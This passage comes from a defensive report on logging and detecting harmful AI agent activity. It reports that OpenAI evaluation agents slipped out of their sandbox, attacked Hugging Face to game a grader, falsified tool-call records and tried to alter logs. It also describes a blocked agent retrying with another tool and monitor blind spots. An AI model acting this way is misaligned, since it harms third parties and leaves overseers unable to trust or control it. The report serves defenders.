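When a process writes to a file, the process is the source and the file is the target, and a read reverses these roles. Under this rule a process that picks up a mark keeps it, so the record tends to include false links. If a job scheduler reads one file that an agent wrote, the scheduler becomes marked, and so does every job it starts after that. Cui and colleagues accept some false links in order to miss fewer real ones, and they point out that a mark doesn't prove that any data moved.

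The researchers tested a scenario in which an agent's script wrote a file, another program renamed it and an independent program read it. Langfuse, a platform that records what an application reports about its own model calls and tools, could not trace the chain past the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the expected chain in all 120 runs, which covered two versions of the software on two types of processor. This is good evidence that the result is repeatable, but every run used the same scenario, which the researchers designed around their own rules.

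Agent-Warden also linked a read that happened tens of seconds after the agent's main task ended. Its file marks may not last until a nightly job, because it keeps them in memory. They disappear at a restart and can disappear earlier if the system runs short of memory. The prototype also doesn't cover every way Linux lets programs exchange data.

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restricts an agent instead of only recording it. An administrator writes a policy about files, processes and connections, and software checks that it doesn't contradict basic security rules. A monitor then compares the agent's system calls with the policy. One permission lets an agent use a credential without reading it. Rules can also depend on earlier events. For example, an agent might lose permission to send anything over the network once it opens a sensitive file.

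That last rule would suit an agent with a local model better than one with a hosted model. With a hosted model, the harness couldn't send another prompt after reading the sensitive file, so the task would stop. An exception for the model provider would let the task continue, but would also let the provider receive the file.

| | AgentSight | Agent-Warden | ClawLess |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Records model traffic, processes, files and connections | Records processes and ordinary files | Restricts system calls under a policy |
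| How it relates events | Ancestry, timing and arguments, then a second model | Marks that spread between processes and files | Rules that can depend on earlier actions |
| What it trusts | The kernel and the recorder | The kernel, the hardware and the program that loads the recorder | Its own monitor and the hardware |
| Reported results | Average slowdown of 2.9%; three case studies | Expected chain in 120 of 120 runs; slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5% | No measured results |

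ClawLess assumes the worst of the agent, that it can mount sophisticated attacks and will eventually turn malicious. But it also assumes that the monitor has no flaws, and Lu and colleagues concede that no flawless software exists in practice. The design is useful to learn from, but too untested to rely on.

### Records with more than one explanation

Most endpoint products on sale record actions without the prompt that led to them, which can make their purpose hard to determine. In a case from July 2026, Elastic, which sells endpoint monitoring, examined a Claude Code session on a developer's Mac. Shells running under the agent logged in to a web application and fetched spending figures. The session also made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet and installed start-up entries to keep it that way. Elastic concluded that the records could fit a developer managing a private dashboard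 remotely with the agent's help, or something more serious. Several detection rules raised alerts, but none covered the whole sequence.

The user's request would be the most useful missing evidence here. If the developer had asked for remote access to a dashboard, most of these steps would make sense, but an analyst would still need to rule out prompt injection.

Alspach (2026) interviews SentinelOne's product chief in *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*. Corde correctly argues that network gateways miss what agents do to files. He goes too far in saying that traditional endpoint tools can't see agents, because agents sit inside their own platforms. Elastic's software recorded the session in detail, but not the prompt, which SentinelOne promises its new product will add.

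Rules written to detect human attackers can also flag ordinary agent work as hostile. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines records from the company's Windows customers. According to 葉 (2026), in *AI 編碼工具觸發端點資安規則 恐模糊正常與惡意行為界線*, the data covered seven days in June 2026. Credential access made up 56.2% of the activity Sophos blocked, and running programs 28.8%. Of the credential alerts, 42.6% involved a program decrypting login data stored in a browser.

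Some of these alerts had mundane causes. A browsing add-on for Claude Code unlocked saved browser data, and Cursor wrote to the folder of programs that launch when Windows starts. When Sophos blocked Codex from downloading a Python installer with one tool, Codex immediately tried another, as an intruder would. The percentages describe what Sophos blocked, so an organisation can't use them to estimate how many of its agent sessions will trigger a rule.

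The Hacker News (2026) reports that Sophos recommends treating the two main groups of alerts differently. Rules about running programs can make exceptions for a known agent's processes, its working folder or a download source with a good reputation, but rules about credentials should stay strict. This is sensible, because an agent that reads browser passwords for a harmless reason has still read them. Elastic likewise advises against closing serious alerts automatically just because a trusted agent appears in the process tree.

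### The source of the 94.1% noise figure

The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that 94.1% of AI-related security alerts are noise and 5.8% are genuine risks. Both figures come from Intezer's article of the same title (2026), published a month earlier, so the two articles count as one source. Intezer sells software that investigates alerts, so it benefits when companies receive many useless ones.

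The definitions matter a great deal here. Intezer sorted the alerts into three groups:

- An attack is a confirmed compromise.
- A security risk is a real exposure without a compromise, such as a coding agent running with its permission safeguards turned off.
- Noise is legitimate activity that set off a rule written before AI agents existed.

The 94.1% figure therefore measures how poorly old rules fit new software, not the error rate of endpoint monitoring in general. It excludes harmful actions that raised no alert. Better rules could lower it even if agents behaved the same way.

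AI-related alerts made up only 0.43% of all the alerts Intezer counted. In a million alerts, that would be about 4,300, of which roughly 250 would be genuine risks and the rest noise. About one AI-related alert in 17 was therefore a genuine risk, a higher share than many security rules produce.

The growth in alerts is the larger concern. AI-related alerts rose by 685% from February to June 2026, or about 67% a month if the growth was steady. Intezer warns that a team sized for today's volume will be too small within a quarter. An organisation can keep the number down by fixing the cause of each repeated alert, for instance by changing the agent's settings so that it no longer opens the browser's password store.

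### Passwords and private data in the records

Endpoint records can expose secrets such as passwords. In the session Elastic examined, the agent put a user name and password in a command. Process records include a program's arguments, so the password went into the security log, where every analyst with access could read it. A recorder should remove text that matches known password formats before it stores an event, and the log needs the same access controls as the systems whose passwords it may hold.

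AgentSight collects more sensitive material because it also copies prompts and replies, but on a laptop its filter limits the record to the agent and its descendant processes. This protects the developer's privacy and reduces the volume of data. Agent-Warden's marks can spread to the developer's own programs. If the developer opens a file the agent wrote, the text editor becomes marked, and the trace starts to include the developer's own work.

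Analysing the recorded data can disclose it a second time. AgentSight passes its trace to another language model, and if an outside company hosts that model, the trace leaves the organisation. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, first tried hosted models when it investigated a break-in in July 2026, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it then ran a downloadable model on its own infrastructure, so none of the credentials in the records left its systems.

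### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The intruders in that case were OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, some of which were probably impossible. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but it let them install software packages through an internal service. The agents used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how an automated grader would score the agents' exercises.

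A rule that checks only destinations would have treated the messages as ordinary traffic to an approved address. Even so, OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent exchanging messages and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July response did not know the significance |
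| 27 June | A security tool reported a scan of network ports | Responders traced it to an evaluation and its message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders investigating an outage found that someone had gained administrator control of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

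The June alert came from network monitoring, which did catch something important. The alert didn't help because the people who received it let the evaluation continue. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI took about a week to find out (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI also had software monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered most of its internal coding agents, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but OpenAI made it in hindsight, after studying the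 incident and improving its monitors' ability to find similar behaviour.

### What the investigators could establish

METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and tool calls. At least 96 of the transcripts (about 7%) included falsified tool calls, where the transcript showed one command but a different one had run. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents wanted to deceive the automated grader, and METR found no sign in their reasoning that they were trying to deceive people.

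OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since OpenAI supplied the transcripts in which METR found the false entries. Even if OpenAI is right about the graders, investigators received partly false records.

| Question | What the records supported | What stayed uncertain |
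|---|---|---|
| Did METR have the right agents? | It traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that its agents produced well over 95% of activity on the main message board | A small share of communication took place elsewhere |
| Were the transcripts complete? | They covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board | Most lacked a small part, often because a container had reset |
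| Were they accurate? | The false entries that METR found were obvious | Subtler ones could have escaped notice |
| When did each action happen? | METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones | Individual times may be slightly wrong |
| Had anyone altered the messages? | METR found attempts to edit or delete them, but none that succeeded | Agents had gained administrator access before OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July |

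The records were also too long for the investigators to read in full during their six days on site, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, using roughly $400,000 worth of credits. METR caught the model making errors and sometimes adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and couldn't rule out deliberate deception. An organisation that has a model review its agents' logs should use a different model from the one under review and have people check a sample of the original records.

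Hugging Face's records were a separate source of evidence. Its monitoring had flagged the intrusion by connecting several weaker signals, and its analysts reconstructed the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. They could tell what the intruder had done, but not which model was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own investigation. Because the two companies' records agreed, they were stronger evidence than a transcript from either company could have been.

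### Keeping records beyond the agent's reach

Agent-Warden's designers assume that the agent never gains control of the kernel. OpenAI's agents broke a similar assumption on 9 July, when one gained full control of the virtual machine beneath its sandbox, and again on 19 July, when others took over a machine in OpenAI's research cluster. Once an agent controls the kernel, a recorder on that machine is no longer reliable. Zheng and colleagues describe the kernel boundary as "tamper-proof", which is true only while the kernel is intact.

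Stronger isolation makes a takeover less likely. Docker containers share the host's kernel, so one flaw in that kernel can expose the whole machine. Lu and colleagues count 37 published vulnerabilities in Docker over ten years, compared with one for containers that put a separate, smaller kernel between the agent and the host. Part of this difference is because Docker has many more users and gets more scrutiny.

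What a recorder can log depends on where it runs. On Linux, a recorder on the host can log processes in every container that shares its kernel, while the agent stays inside one of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a recorder on the host can't follow individual processes inside it. An organisation that runs its agent in a virtual machine therefore needs a recorder inside the machine and an independent network record outside, in case the recorder becomes unreliable.

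The endpoint should send each event to another machine as soon as it occurs, and, as with a flow log, no identity the agent can use should have access to the stored events. If an agent later takes over the endpoint, it can falsify new events, but the earlier ones remain and may include the takeover. In METR's transcripts, the preparations for falsifying tool calls stayed visible even when the later calls were false.

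If the network log shows an endpoint exchanging data with a model provider while the recorder on that endpoint reports no activity, someone should find out why. The cause will usually be a crashed recorder or a failed update, but until someone checks, the organisation has no reliable account of what the agent is doing on that machine.

Someone also needs the authority to act on what the records show. OpenAI has since added more sensors to its research machines and now requires reasoning monitors on tool-using training and evaluations of its stronger models. In June, the run continued despite an unexplained alert. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

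## Testing what the combined records catch

The simplest way to test a set of monitoring records is to have an agent do something harmless and then look for it in the logs. This shows whether the recorders work. The number of harmful actions an organisation would notice also depends on how accurately its detectors classify the records and how many false alarms its staff must read.

### Four harmless tests

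In the first three tests below, a tester gives the agent an ordinary instruction that includes a random string, such as `marker-7f3k9q`, to make the event easy to find. In the fourth, the tester identifies the event by its time.

| Test | Where it should appear | What a missing entry can mean |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a file with the string in its name, then deletes it | Endpoint record: a write and a deletion, with the full path. Gateway log: the tool calls | The recorder skips that folder or doesn't log deletions |
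| The agent runs a script with the string in its name, which waits five seconds and exits | Endpoint record: a process start, with parents leading back to the harness | The recorder is off, doesn't cover that container, or only lists processes once a minute |
| The agent reads an invented customer record that contains the string | Gateway log: the text, in the next prompt. DLP: an alert, if a rule covers such records | The agent isn't using the gateway, or no DLP rule matches |
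| The agent requests a page from badssl.com that has an expired certificate | Intercepting proxy's log: a refused connection. Endpoint record: the attempt | The traffic took another path, or the proxy exempts the site |

If the agent receives the page in the fourth test, the certificate check has failed, whatever the log contains. Four of 13 company gateways failed this way by default in the 2018 tests. For the third test, an invented customer is better than a well-known test card number, because an administrator may have set the DLP software to ignore such numbers.

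When an entry is missing, the tester should first confirm that the action happened, for instance by asking a colleague to watch the folder. The tester should then check the recorder's own output on the endpoint. If the event is there but not in the central log, the recorder works and the fault is in forwarding or filtering.

A developer should also repeat the file and process tests from a terminal. If the records match the agent's, the organisation can detect these actions but can't tell whether the agent or the developer took them.

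One successful test is weak evidence that a recorder is reliable. If a recorder captures a test event 20 times out of 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 successes in a row. A script can run the tests every hour, which also reveals when a recorder stops working.

Some organisations leave false records in place permanently as decoys. CISA published guidance on these in September 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *CISA Releases Cyber Decoy Guidance to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Defenses*). A person has no reason to open a decoy file, but an agent searching a whole folder may open it innocently. An agent using a decoy password is therefore a much stronger warning sign than an agent reading one.

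### Matching network and endpoint records

In the hypothetical flow record from the first section, 192.0.2.17 contacted 203.0.113.80 from port 51522 at 14:02:07. An analyst can identify the responsible program in four steps.

1. **Machine.** The analyst looks up which endpoint had the address 192.0.2.17 at that time. Office networks often reassign addresses, so this requires the log of address assignments.
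2. **Process.** The analyst searches that endpoint's connection events for the same destination and the same source port, 51522. If the recorder doesn't keep source ports, several simultaneous connections to one model provider look identical.
3. **Time.** The event should fall close to the start of the flow, after allowing for any difference between the two clocks. Machines reuse port numbers, so an event from an hour earlier probably belongs to another connection. The harmless tests are a convenient way to measure the clock difference.
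4. **Origin.** The analyst follows the process's parents back to the agent's harness or to a person's terminal.

If the traffic goes through a proxy, the proxy makes the outer connection, so the analyst first has to match the endpoint to the proxy's log.

| Mismatch | Likely harmless cause | Cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The network log has a connection that the endpoint record lacks | The recorder crashed, or doesn't cover a virtual machine | Someone disabled or altered the recorder |
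| The endpoint record has a connection that the network log lacks | The traffic stayed on the machine, or the laptop was at home | The traffic left by a route nobody monitors |
| The gateway log has a tool call but no process started | The user refused it, or the harness did the work itself | The transcript is false |
| A process descends from the harness but no tool call matches it | The harness was doing its own housekeeping | The agent's model traffic bypasses the gateway |

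Most mismatches will be harmless, so the trend is more useful than any single case. If 97% of an endpoint's connections normally have a match and the figure falls to 70% one day, someone should find out what changed.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends this kind of check, using several independent monitoring systems to compare an agent's reports with system logs. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, which makes matching the records much easier than when the agent shares a developer's account.

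### A coverage calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that agents take 100 harmful actions. Of these, 40 cross the network, and the organisation decrypts the traffic containing 30 of those 40. A detector flags 80% of what it can read.

caught = 100 × 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 24

A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as 80% effective, even though it misses 76 of the 100 actions. A perfect detector would catch 30. The same detector would catch 32 if all 40 network actions were decrypted. Both improvements together would catch at most 40, because the other 60 actions never reach the network monitor.

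Now suppose the organisation adds endpoint records that cover 90 of the 100 actions, with a detector that flags 60% of those, or 54. The combined total depends on how often the two detectors flag the same action:

caught by either = 24 + 54 − caught by both

| Relationship between the detectors | Caught by both | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|
| They never flag the same action | 0 | 78 |
| Their results are independent | 13 | 65 |
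| The network detector flags only actions that the endpoint detector also flags | 24 | 54 |

In the last row, both detectors miss the same 46 actions, so the network detector adds nothing to the total. This could easily happen in practice. For example, if both detectors have a rule that ignores a trusted agent, they will both miss its mistakes.

An organisation can estimate how much its network and endpoint detectors overlap by staging test actions. Suppose it stages 50, and the network detector flags 12, the endpoint detector flags 27, and 11 are flagged by both. Together they catch 28, only one more than the endpoint detector alone. A team that had only the two separate totals could not work this out.

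The calculation treats all harmful actions as equal, so it is worth doing separately for disclosures and for local damage. An average of the two can hide a complete failure on one of them.

### Why most alerts are false

Harmful sessions are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990), so about one alert in 12 is real. At 15 minutes each, the 109 alerts take about 27 hours to review.

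Improving detection to 100% would add one real alert and leave all the false ones. Reducing false alarms or requiring two detectors to agree helps far more. The last two rows of the table assume two detectors with the same accuracy and independent errors.

| Arrangement | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, 1% false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| One detector, 0.1% false alarms | 9 | 10 | 47% |
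| Two detectors, alert if either fires | 9.9 | 199 | 5% |
| Two detectors, alert only if both fire | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |

The coverage calculation counted an action as caught if either detector flagged it. That rule catches the most but roughly doubles the false alarms. Requiring both detectors to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses one more session and can't catch anything that only one detector covers, such as a local deletion. A reasonable compromise is to interrupt someone immediately when both fire and to put single alerts in a queue. Results from real detectors will fall between these rows, because an unusual but harmless session tends to set off both.

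In August 2026, CISA published the results of two simulated attacks that showed the effect of false alarms. It had run them at the same time, with similar methods. In one, a government organisation detected nothing, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Thousands of false alarms, many rated as more severe, hid the real alerts. Staff reviewed one real alert but dismissed it because they couldn't tell who owned the affected system. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that the analysts had no written procedure for passing a case on, so they waited when in doubt.

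The other organisation, a water utility, isolated the first three affected computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) credits this to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act, rather than to a bigger budget. WaterISAC is the water industry's own security body, so it had reason to welcome the result. The utility's success was partial, because after its staff gave the testers a foothold so that the exercise could continue, the testers gained full control of the network and reached every employee's email.

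Two organisations are too few to show how common either outcome is, but the problem isn't new. In an earlier exercise, CISA (2024) found that a US federal agency did not collect, keep or analyse its logs effectively.

### Laptop, build container and hosted sandbox

Which records are practical to collect depends heavily on where the agent runs. The table compares a developer's laptop, a build container (a short-lived container on a company server that compiles and tests code) and a hosted sandbox, which the agent's supplier runs on its own machines.

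| | Developer's laptop | Build container | Hosted sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network record | Mixes the agent's traffic with the user's, and has gaps when the laptop is elsewhere | Clean, if each container holds one agent | Only what the supplier provides |
| Model exchange | Gateway or harness log | Gateway log | Supplier's log, if customers can export it |
| Files and processes | Endpoint product, which also records the developer's own work | Recorder on the host | Usually only what the agent reports |
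| TLS interception | Possible, but exposes personal traffic | Practical, with the root certificate only in the container | Only if the supplier supports it |
| What a mistake can damage | Personal files, saved passwords, other projects | The source code and whatever the build credentials can reach | The copied files and any connected services |

The build container is the easiest of the three to monitor. The main difficulty is that it disappears when the job ends, so the recorder has to send events elsewhere while the job is running.

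A laptop provides nearly as many records, but they are harder to interpret and more intrusive to collect. The agent can also do the most harm there, as the published cases of deleted files show.

A customer using a hosted sandbox has to rely on the supplier's records and can check them only from outside. If the sandbox pushes code to the customer's repository or queries its database, those services keep their own logs, which the customer can compare with the supplier's. The customer can also still use the harmless tests, by running the marker script and asking the supplier to produce the entry, preferably before signing the contract.

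### Removing access instead of watching it

Suppose the two detectors in the coverage example are independent and miss 35 of the 100 harmful actions. If the organisation removes access that 40 of the 100 actions needed, and the detectors do equally well on the remaining 60, they miss 21. To get the same result from better detection alone, the organisation would have to raise its catch rate from 65% to 79%. Removing access also prevents the harm, whereas a detector may report it after the files are gone. Removing access raises no false alarms, but it blocks some legitimate work.

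The guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and can write to the whole file system. A user asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. A detector might notice the deletion, but denying the agent access to the logs would prevent it.

Restrictions make an agent less useful. A coding agent without internet access can't install a missing package, and one with read-only access to a project can't fix a bug in it. If restrictions interrupt work too often, developers will look for ways to switch them off.

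An organisation can measure how much proposed restrictions would hinder its agents by having them repeat 50 tasks they have already completed, with the restrictions in place. If 45 still succeed, the five failures show which permissions the work needs. Often the organisation can fix these failures by granting a narrower permission, such as access to one package registry, instead of restoring full access.

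An organisation can require a person's approval for actions that an agent sometimes needs but that are hard to undo. The Australian-led guidance suggests this for system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress, meaning traffic that leaves the organisation. The first two are sensible, but approving every outgoing connection is unrealistic for most agents. Runs in the *ANT* dataset averaged about 89 flows each, and a person asked to approve that many will stop reading the requests. Approving each new destination once makes more sense.

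The same guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That is stricter than it sounds, since it arguably rules out an agent that edits a company's main product. Backups are an easier safeguard for files. They don't prevent deletion, but they let the organisation restore what was lost, with some delay, provided the agent can't delete the backups as well.

### Published tests of detection products

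Independent tests can help a buyer choose a detector, but the main ones imitate human intruders. The latest published enterprise round of ATT&CK Evaluations, released in December 2025 (MITRE, 2025), imitated two groups, the criminals known as Scattered Spider and the Chinese state-sponsored spies known as Mustang Panda. It also included attacks on cloud services for the first time. Eleven vendors took part. MITRE publishes the results without ranking the vendors, so each vendor can present them favorably in its marketing.

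CrowdStrike's *5 Things to Know About the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* claims 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives. Sophos also claims 100% detection, for all 90 parts of the simulated attacks. According to a footnote, Sophos's result comes from the "Configuration Change" run, a second run that follows changes to a product's settings and that a customer facing a real attack does not get.

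Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, by a research firm that advises buyers, describes differences that these claims leave out:

- CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful of alerts for each attack, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds. Forrester attributes the lower numbers to better grouping of related alerts, not to missed activity.
- In a test made up entirely of harmless activity, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it.
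- Devices without the vendor's software were a blind spot for many products.
- MITRE dropped one test because it was too hard to tell an attacker's changes to login settings from an administrator's legitimate ones.

The dropped test is the most relevant to agents. If the experts who designed the attack couldn't cleanly separate it from normal administration, a product will struggle to tell an agent's harmful changes from its helpful ones, because both come from the same program with the same permissions.

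*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the number of vendors taking part in MITRE's evaluations fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, when Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all withdrew. Buyers therefore can't use the 2025 results to compare some of the most widely used products. MITRE's chief technology officer conceded that the team had perhaps made the test too hard. Field Effect (2026), a security company, has announced that it will take part in the 2026 evaluations.

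SE Labs, a British testing company, is running a rival programme called PIVOT, with results due in January 2027. PIVOT follows each attack from start to finish and separates products that stopped the attack early from those that noticed it but let it continue, a distinction that a simple detection rate doesn't show.

Other figures are harder to use. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reported that 11 of 14 products passed its test of endpoint protection, but buyers can't work out a miss rate from a pass. Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) draws on more than 338 million simulated attacks. The 37% is the share of actions blocked once an intruder is already inside, and it doesn't measure detection. Picus sells attack simulations, so it benefits from a low figure, but its sample is far larger than any laboratory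 test's.

None of these results shows whether a product would detect an agent deleting the wrong folder while carrying out a task for its user. An organisation has to test that itself, using a folder of files it doesn't need.

### Official guidance on logging agents

Governments began to publish specific advice on monitoring agents in 2026. The Australian-led guidance recommends monitoring an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, and warns that tools may act outside the boundary of the monitoring system. A local program that an agent starts is one example. The guidance also acknowledges that agents' logs are large and repetitive, which makes useful signals hard to extract.

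Most of its recommendations are a single line, so an organisation has to turn them into something it can check.

| Recommendation | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| Log which tools an agent uses, in a form people can read | Ask someone outside the security team to explain one session from its log |
| Give agents no write access to logs | Under the agent's own account, try to delete a dummy log entry; the system should refuse |
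| Compare what an agent says with what it did | For ten sessions, compare the agent's final summary with the endpoint's file events |
| Hold requests to delete logs until a person approves them | Submit a request for a dummy log and see who receives it |

The guidance also lists "internal reasoning" among the things to monitor, but a customer can't monitor all of it if the model provider encrypts parts of it.

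Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies to monitor the errors that failed tool calls return. A refused action can be an early warning, as it may have been at Intel. The agency also recommends a "control tower", a central layer that monitors and manages all of an organisation's agents. By contrast, the government organisation in CISA's exercise had several security teams whose endpoint tools shared no information.

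In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended live monitoring and a way to interrupt or halt an agent. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA issued new defensive guidance in December. An organisation can test its response time by giving an agent a long, harmless task, raising a dummy alert and timing how long someone takes to stop the agent. The test should include a weekend, since agents keep running when the people responsible for them are at home.
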